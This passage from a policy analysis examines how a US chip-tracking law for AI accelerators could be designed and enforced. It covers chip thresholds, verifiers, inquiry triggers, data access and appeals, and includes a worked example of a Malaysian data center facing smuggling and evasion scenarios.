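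That failure may have had more to do with the number chosen than with the idea. A limit of 200 gigabytes per second would have covered the A800 and H800 but no gaming cards. It would start to cover gaming cards once they adopt the next version of the ordinary connector, which reaches about 256. Slow links also do little to stop a company from running finished models, since many fit on a few chips.

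The best available boundary for a tracking rule is probably to require a mechanism on any chip that exceeds the speed limit and also has either fast links or the large, fast memory of a data-center chip. A manufacturer would have to give up something valuable to avoid the rule, and a gaming card wouldn't be covered just because it got faster. BIS already has much of the information it would need, because the January 2026 rule makes applicants report link speed, memory and peak power.

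Both numbers would still need regular review, and Congress could make them harder to tighten than to relax. Another June 2026 amendment on chip exports (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee for Export Policy to add to or change its list of covered chips. Congress could require a similar vote, after public comment, for any change that would cover new products, while leaving BIS free to raise a limit quickly when ordinary computers catch up.

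## Writing a rule and applying it to one data center

After choosing which chips a tracking rule covers, Congress still has to decide who runs the location servers, who holds the records, what triggers an inquiry, who may see the data, how an owner contests a finding, and when the authority expires. The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves most of these choices to the Commerce Department and sets no expiry date.

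CSET's proposed trial period would let companies choose a form of location check before BIS decides whether to require one. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also favors letting companies choose, because they would control the process and still be accountable for the result.

In a flexible trial, a dishonest company will choose the method it can cheat most easily. BIS could test the methods by asking some cooperative data centers to disconnect a few chips without warning, then checking which methods detect the disconnected chips. Without such tests, the trial would mostly measure how well honest companies handle the paperwork.

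### Who runs the servers and holds the records

To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD run the landmark servers.

Nvidia has a head start because its fleet software already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, using both network delay and data from the machines (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The software is free for customers (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). But Nvidia would be reporting on companies it wants to keep selling to.

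BIS has no sales to lose, but it has few staff, and foreign buyers would have to connect their machines to US government servers. A third party avoids both problems, though it may have interests of its own. GeoComply sells location checks, and its paper with ASF, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, calls a chip's private key "unextractable." Tee and Happel's warning about key extraction suggests that the key can be extracted.

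A certified third party still seems the best choice of verifier, provided that BIS assigns and pays the verifier, as it should with auditors, and can replace it.

CSET wants a single body to keep track of each chip's intended location, and that body could be BIS, the chip designers or a third party. If responsibility instead passed to each new owner, a seller could always blame the next company in the chain.

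BIS and the verifier could also divide the records. BIS would hold a short central record that names the responsible company but not the site's address, and it wouldn't receive daily results for chips that passed. The verifier would get only chip numbers and permitted countries, so it wouldn't know who owned a chip. The two would have to match their records during an inquiry, which takes time, but a thief would need to break into both to get both sets of records.

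### What should trigger an inquiry

The March committee text quoted by Rehman required the final rule to make companies report chips that a mechanism couldn't account for, but the June text makes that optional. Neither version specifies how long companies have to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting.

Reporting every failed check would warn BIS earliest but would also overwhelm investigators with false alarms. Waiting for repeated failures would reduce the false alarms but give a smuggler more time.

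The deadline for reporting a chip to BIS should depend on the evidence. If a chip licensed for Malaysia replies very quickly to a landmark server in Seoul, it can't be in Malaysia, so the verifier should tell BIS that day. The same applies to signs of tampering, such as altered firmware. A chip may fail to reply for many innocent reasons, so the verifier should allow it a few days before reporting it.

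### Who may see the results

| Who wants access | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licensing officers | They can stop the next shipment | They may hold old false alarms against a company |
| Other US agencies | They can compare a gap with customs or intelligence data | They may use the data for another purpose |
| The host government | It may be more willing to allow inspections | An official there could warn the smuggler |
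| The public | Totals by country and reseller would show whether the system works | Results for individual sites would show thieves where the chips are |

Huizenga's June text applies the confidentiality provision of existing export law, which mainly restricts release to the public. It doesn't limit what officials may use the records for. Congress could limit that use to investigating diversion and deciding on licenses, and require an open inquiry before anyone outside BIS gets results for a particular chip. The verifier could delete passed checks after 90 days and keep failed ones until the inquiry ends.

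### How an owner contests a finding

The rule should give the owner the timing data behind a finding and let it request a new check from a different landmark server within two days. Many disputes should end with this second test. If it shows that the first server had a fault, the dispute can be resolved without lawyers.

BIS could hear appeals in the remaining disputes quickly, and its reviewers would understand the technology, but they would be judging their own colleagues. A court would be independent but slow, and export law exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. A small technical panel outside BIS, with 30 days to decide, would be a reasonable compromise.

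The burden of proof should depend on what is at stake. A company that wants more chips should have to account for those it already has, because it holds the repair and sales records. If BIS wants to fine the company, BIS should have to prove the violation.

### When the power expires

If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce's yearly reviews of possible improvements could end in December 2031, while the duty to track chips continued.

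Smugglers can't wait for a permanent power to end, and companies can plan their investments around it. A fixed expiry date forces Congress to look at the results and vote again, though Congress might renew the power inside a defense bill with little debate.

An expiry clause also has to stop the government from continuing the program under other laws. When the Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls running until Congress replaced it in 2018. A chip statute could end routine checks and the federal record after five years, require Commerce to delete the data, and forbid it from continuing the checks or the record under another law. Ordinary license conditions about where chips may go would remain.

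### What the bill says about consultation, foreign privacy law and waivers

The Act requires Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and to hold "robust consultation with the public." When it proposes the rule, Commerce must ask for comments on who must comply and how companies should share information securely and submit notifications. During the initial assessment, it must also hear from companies in the supply chain and from experts in fields including privacy and cybersecurity.

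These duties are weaker than they look. Commerce decides what form the public consultation takes, and the list of people to consult doesn't include foreign governments, even though inspectors need their permission.

The proposed rule must explain how it applies in countries with data-privacy laws or data-localization laws, which require certain data to stay in the country. Commerce must be flexible if those laws call for a different approach. For example, a landmark server inside the country could keep the timing data there and send only a pass-or-fail result abroad. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act covers information about people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a chip's serial number, but it could apply to the names and credentials of the employees who show an inspector around.

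The waiver mainly addresses foreign competition. If untracked Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough, tracking American ones might just drive buyers away. But Commerce would have to make all three of the Act's findings, so it couldn't grant a waiver only because a company found the checks expensive.

Once Commerce makes those findings, its power is broad. Congress gets notice but no vote, the waiver has no time limit, and the Act doesn't require Commerce to publish its analysis. Congress could make each waiver expire after a year and require Commerce to release a public version of its reasons.

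### Objections from both sides

The industry's objection that tracking is untested applies mainly to network checks, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls the toughest of the Act's options. Audits and inventories are already familiar. A trial period addresses much of the remaining objection. The June text also doesn't direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.

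Hoefer objects that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. He is right that a location check can't distinguish between the two, but it can still show whether the chip has left Singapore, which is enough to investigate smuggling.

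Rehman, by contrast, complains that the Act is too slow. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the current one gives it a year. Rehman acknowledges that the deadlines are upper limits and wants Commerce to finish early. Commerce could do that most easily through license conditions, which don't have to wait for the general rule.

Honest companies might also accept the burden more readily if they got something in return. Under the Act, Commerce is to recommend any changes that would allow more flexible exports of chips with these mechanisms. Faster licensing for data centers with a clean record would be an obvious change to recommend.

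### 20,000 accelerators in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has 20,000 accelerators in one data center, and a verifier checks each chip once a day. If 0.1% of checks fail by accident, the verifier will raise about 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. Staff who dismiss that many false alarms will probably dismiss a real one eventually.

Under a three-day rule, the verifier contacts the company only when a chip has failed three daily checks in a row. If the failures are independent, the expected number of false alarms is

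**20,000 × 0.001³ = 0.00002 a day**

or about one every 137 years. A two-day rule would produce one every 50 days.

The three-day rule also makes a real loss easier to see. If the company secretly sold 200 chips, the first day's list would contain about 220. By the third day, almost all the accidental failures would have dropped off, and the 200 sold chips would remain.

The figure of 137 years is far too optimistic, because a broken chip stays broken. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, this site would replace 90 chips a year. If each repair took more than three days, the company would get a query about every four days. Repair records could resolve most of these, but the company should also have to return dead chips to the manufacturer so that it can't sell a working chip and report it as broken.

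The assumption that chips fail checks independently does not hold during a network outage, which affects every chip at once. If a construction crew cuts the site's cable and the repair takes four days, all 20,000 chips fail three checks in a row. Even one such outage per decade would average 2,000 false alarms a year.

The verifier can usually recognize a shared cause from the number of chips that fail on the same day. If failures were independent, more than 40 chips would fail on the same day at this site only about once a century. When more than 40 do, the verifier should open one inquiry into the whole site and check whether other sites using the same landmark server have also stopped responding.

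A dishonest company could also deliberately disconnect the site to hide a delivery truck. The rule should therefore require every chip to answer within a day of the connection returning. If a chip doesn't, the verifier should count it as silent from the start of the outage. An outage of more than a week should lead to a visit.

Three days is enough time to fly a server to China, so the rule can't be expected to intercept shipments. Less frequent checks would be worse. With weekly checks, three failures in a row would take at least two weeks to appear, and prosecutors allege that half a billion dollars' worth of Supermicro servers left in about three weeks.

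### From a silent server to a license decision

Suppose 64 chips in eight of the company's servers fail their checks on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On Wednesday the verifier gives the company five working days to explain. The company replies that the servers are in a storeroom awaiting repair. The verifier asks the company to power up the servers so that the chips can sign a new challenge, but the chips still have not responded when the deadline passes.

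The verifier now sends the 64 chip numbers to BIS, which matches them to the company, opens an inquiry and pauses new deliveries. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with network checks and moving to video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Here, an auditor could direct a video walkthrough the next day while BIS waits for Malaysia's permission to visit. The auditor could ask an employee to hold up a code in front of the storeroom door, which would make it harder to substitute an old recording.

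Two weeks later, an inspector arrives with the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. Five of the eight servers are in the storeroom, but the other three and their 24 chips are gone. Once an engineer powers up the five servers, all 40 of their chips sign correctly. The inspector also checks 298 randomly chosen chips elsewhere in the building and finds them all present. Under the sampling formula, that sample is large enough to give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1% are missing.

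The company then says that a manager sold the three servers to a local reseller, which has since closed. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the inspector's report records the discrepancy, the explanation and any proposed correction, and BIS can use the report when deciding whether to renew licenses. Most Malaysian buyers have needed a license since November 2026, so BIS can refuse to license more chips until the company accounts for the missing ones.

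If the sale broke export rules, BIS could also seek a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. Evidence that the manager knew the servers were going to China would justify a criminal referral. The manufacturer would refuse to service the 24 chips, but the other 19,976 would keep running, so a mistake in the inquiry wouldn't shut down the company's customers.

If the company had instead produced shipping papers for a repair center in Taiwan, and the 24 chips had responded from there, BIS would have lifted the pause. It would also have recorded the cause so that the next inspector would not treat the absence as a previous offense.

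### If the company is dishonest

The three-day rule works against a company that installs its chips and later sells some of them, but not against a front company that never installs them. To cover that case, the rule needs a deadline for the first check, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and a ban on further shipments until the chips respond. The first shipment would still be lost, so new buyers should start with small orders.

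A more skilled company might extract the keys from 1,000 chips, send the chips to China and have another machine in Malaysia answer in their place. The location check would still show 20,000 chips in the right country. An inspector who chose 59 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing 5%, and could then unplug each one to see whether its replies stopped. If the replies continued, another device would have the key. This test fails if the company learns in advance which chips the inspector will choose, or if the auditor is colluding with the company. BIS should therefore assign the auditor and repeat some of the checks.

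If the company keeps every chip in place and rents them to a Chinese developer, none of these safeguards will detect the rental. Senator Scott raised reports of this practice in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand at the December hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript. The remote-access rule covers such rentals above the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which is less than 4% of this site if its chips are H100s. Finding a violation would require customer contracts and billing records, and a hidden owner could make those misleading too.

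### If an official wants the data for something else

Now suppose the company is honest, and a Commerce official preparing for trade talks asks the verifier how many chips were working at each Malaysian data center each day over the past year. The answer would show which companies were expanding and which had idle machines. This information would help a negotiator and be worth a lot to an American competitor.

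A legal limit on the data's use makes the request improper, but it doesn't stop an employee of the verifier from answering. The FBI's exigent letters showed how easily a private company can become too willing to give officials information. A technical limit would be stronger. If the system requires an inquiry number and returns results only for the chips in that inquiry, the official could learn about 24 chips but not 20,000. Deleting passed checks after 90 days also erases most of the year's history.

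The official could open a false inquiry to get around the limit. A log of queries, sent to an inspector general outside BIS, might reveal an inquiry that covered an entire country without any flagged chips. The company should also receive notice within 90 days after an inquiry closes, as the targets of criminal wiretaps generally do, unless a judge allows a delay.

None of this would catch an official who learned something in a genuine inquiry and repeated it in a meeting. Commerce could also openly add trade negotiations to the permitted uses, unless Congress had limited those uses by statute.

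### Signs that the scheme is failing or spreading

Some further uses already have supporters. Rehman wants Commerce to be required to keep the chip records, partly because they could help verify a future AI treaty. Avellar and Grunewald also think their methods could help monitor international agreements. In a 2024 paper for IAPS, Brass and Aarne anticipated that regulators might remotely lock or slow chips in restricted locations. A company that accepted a location check has not agreed to either use, though there may be good arguments for both.

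An outside auditor such as GAO could publish an annual review that looks for these signs:

- BIS or the verifier closes a growing share of alarms without recording a cause.
- Inspectors regularly miss the deadline for visiting sites with unexplained gaps.
- Chinese vendors keep offering restricted chips while the system reports almost none missing.
- Companies report far more broken chips than the manufacturer receives back.
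- Officials search for chips that aren't part of an open inquiry, or agencies use the results for trade, tax or immigration work.
- Commerce keeps data past its deletion date.
- Commerce adds chips, countries or purposes through interim rules that it never makes final.
- The checks continue after their expiry date without a vote in Congress.
- A failed location check begins to slow or stop a chip automatically.
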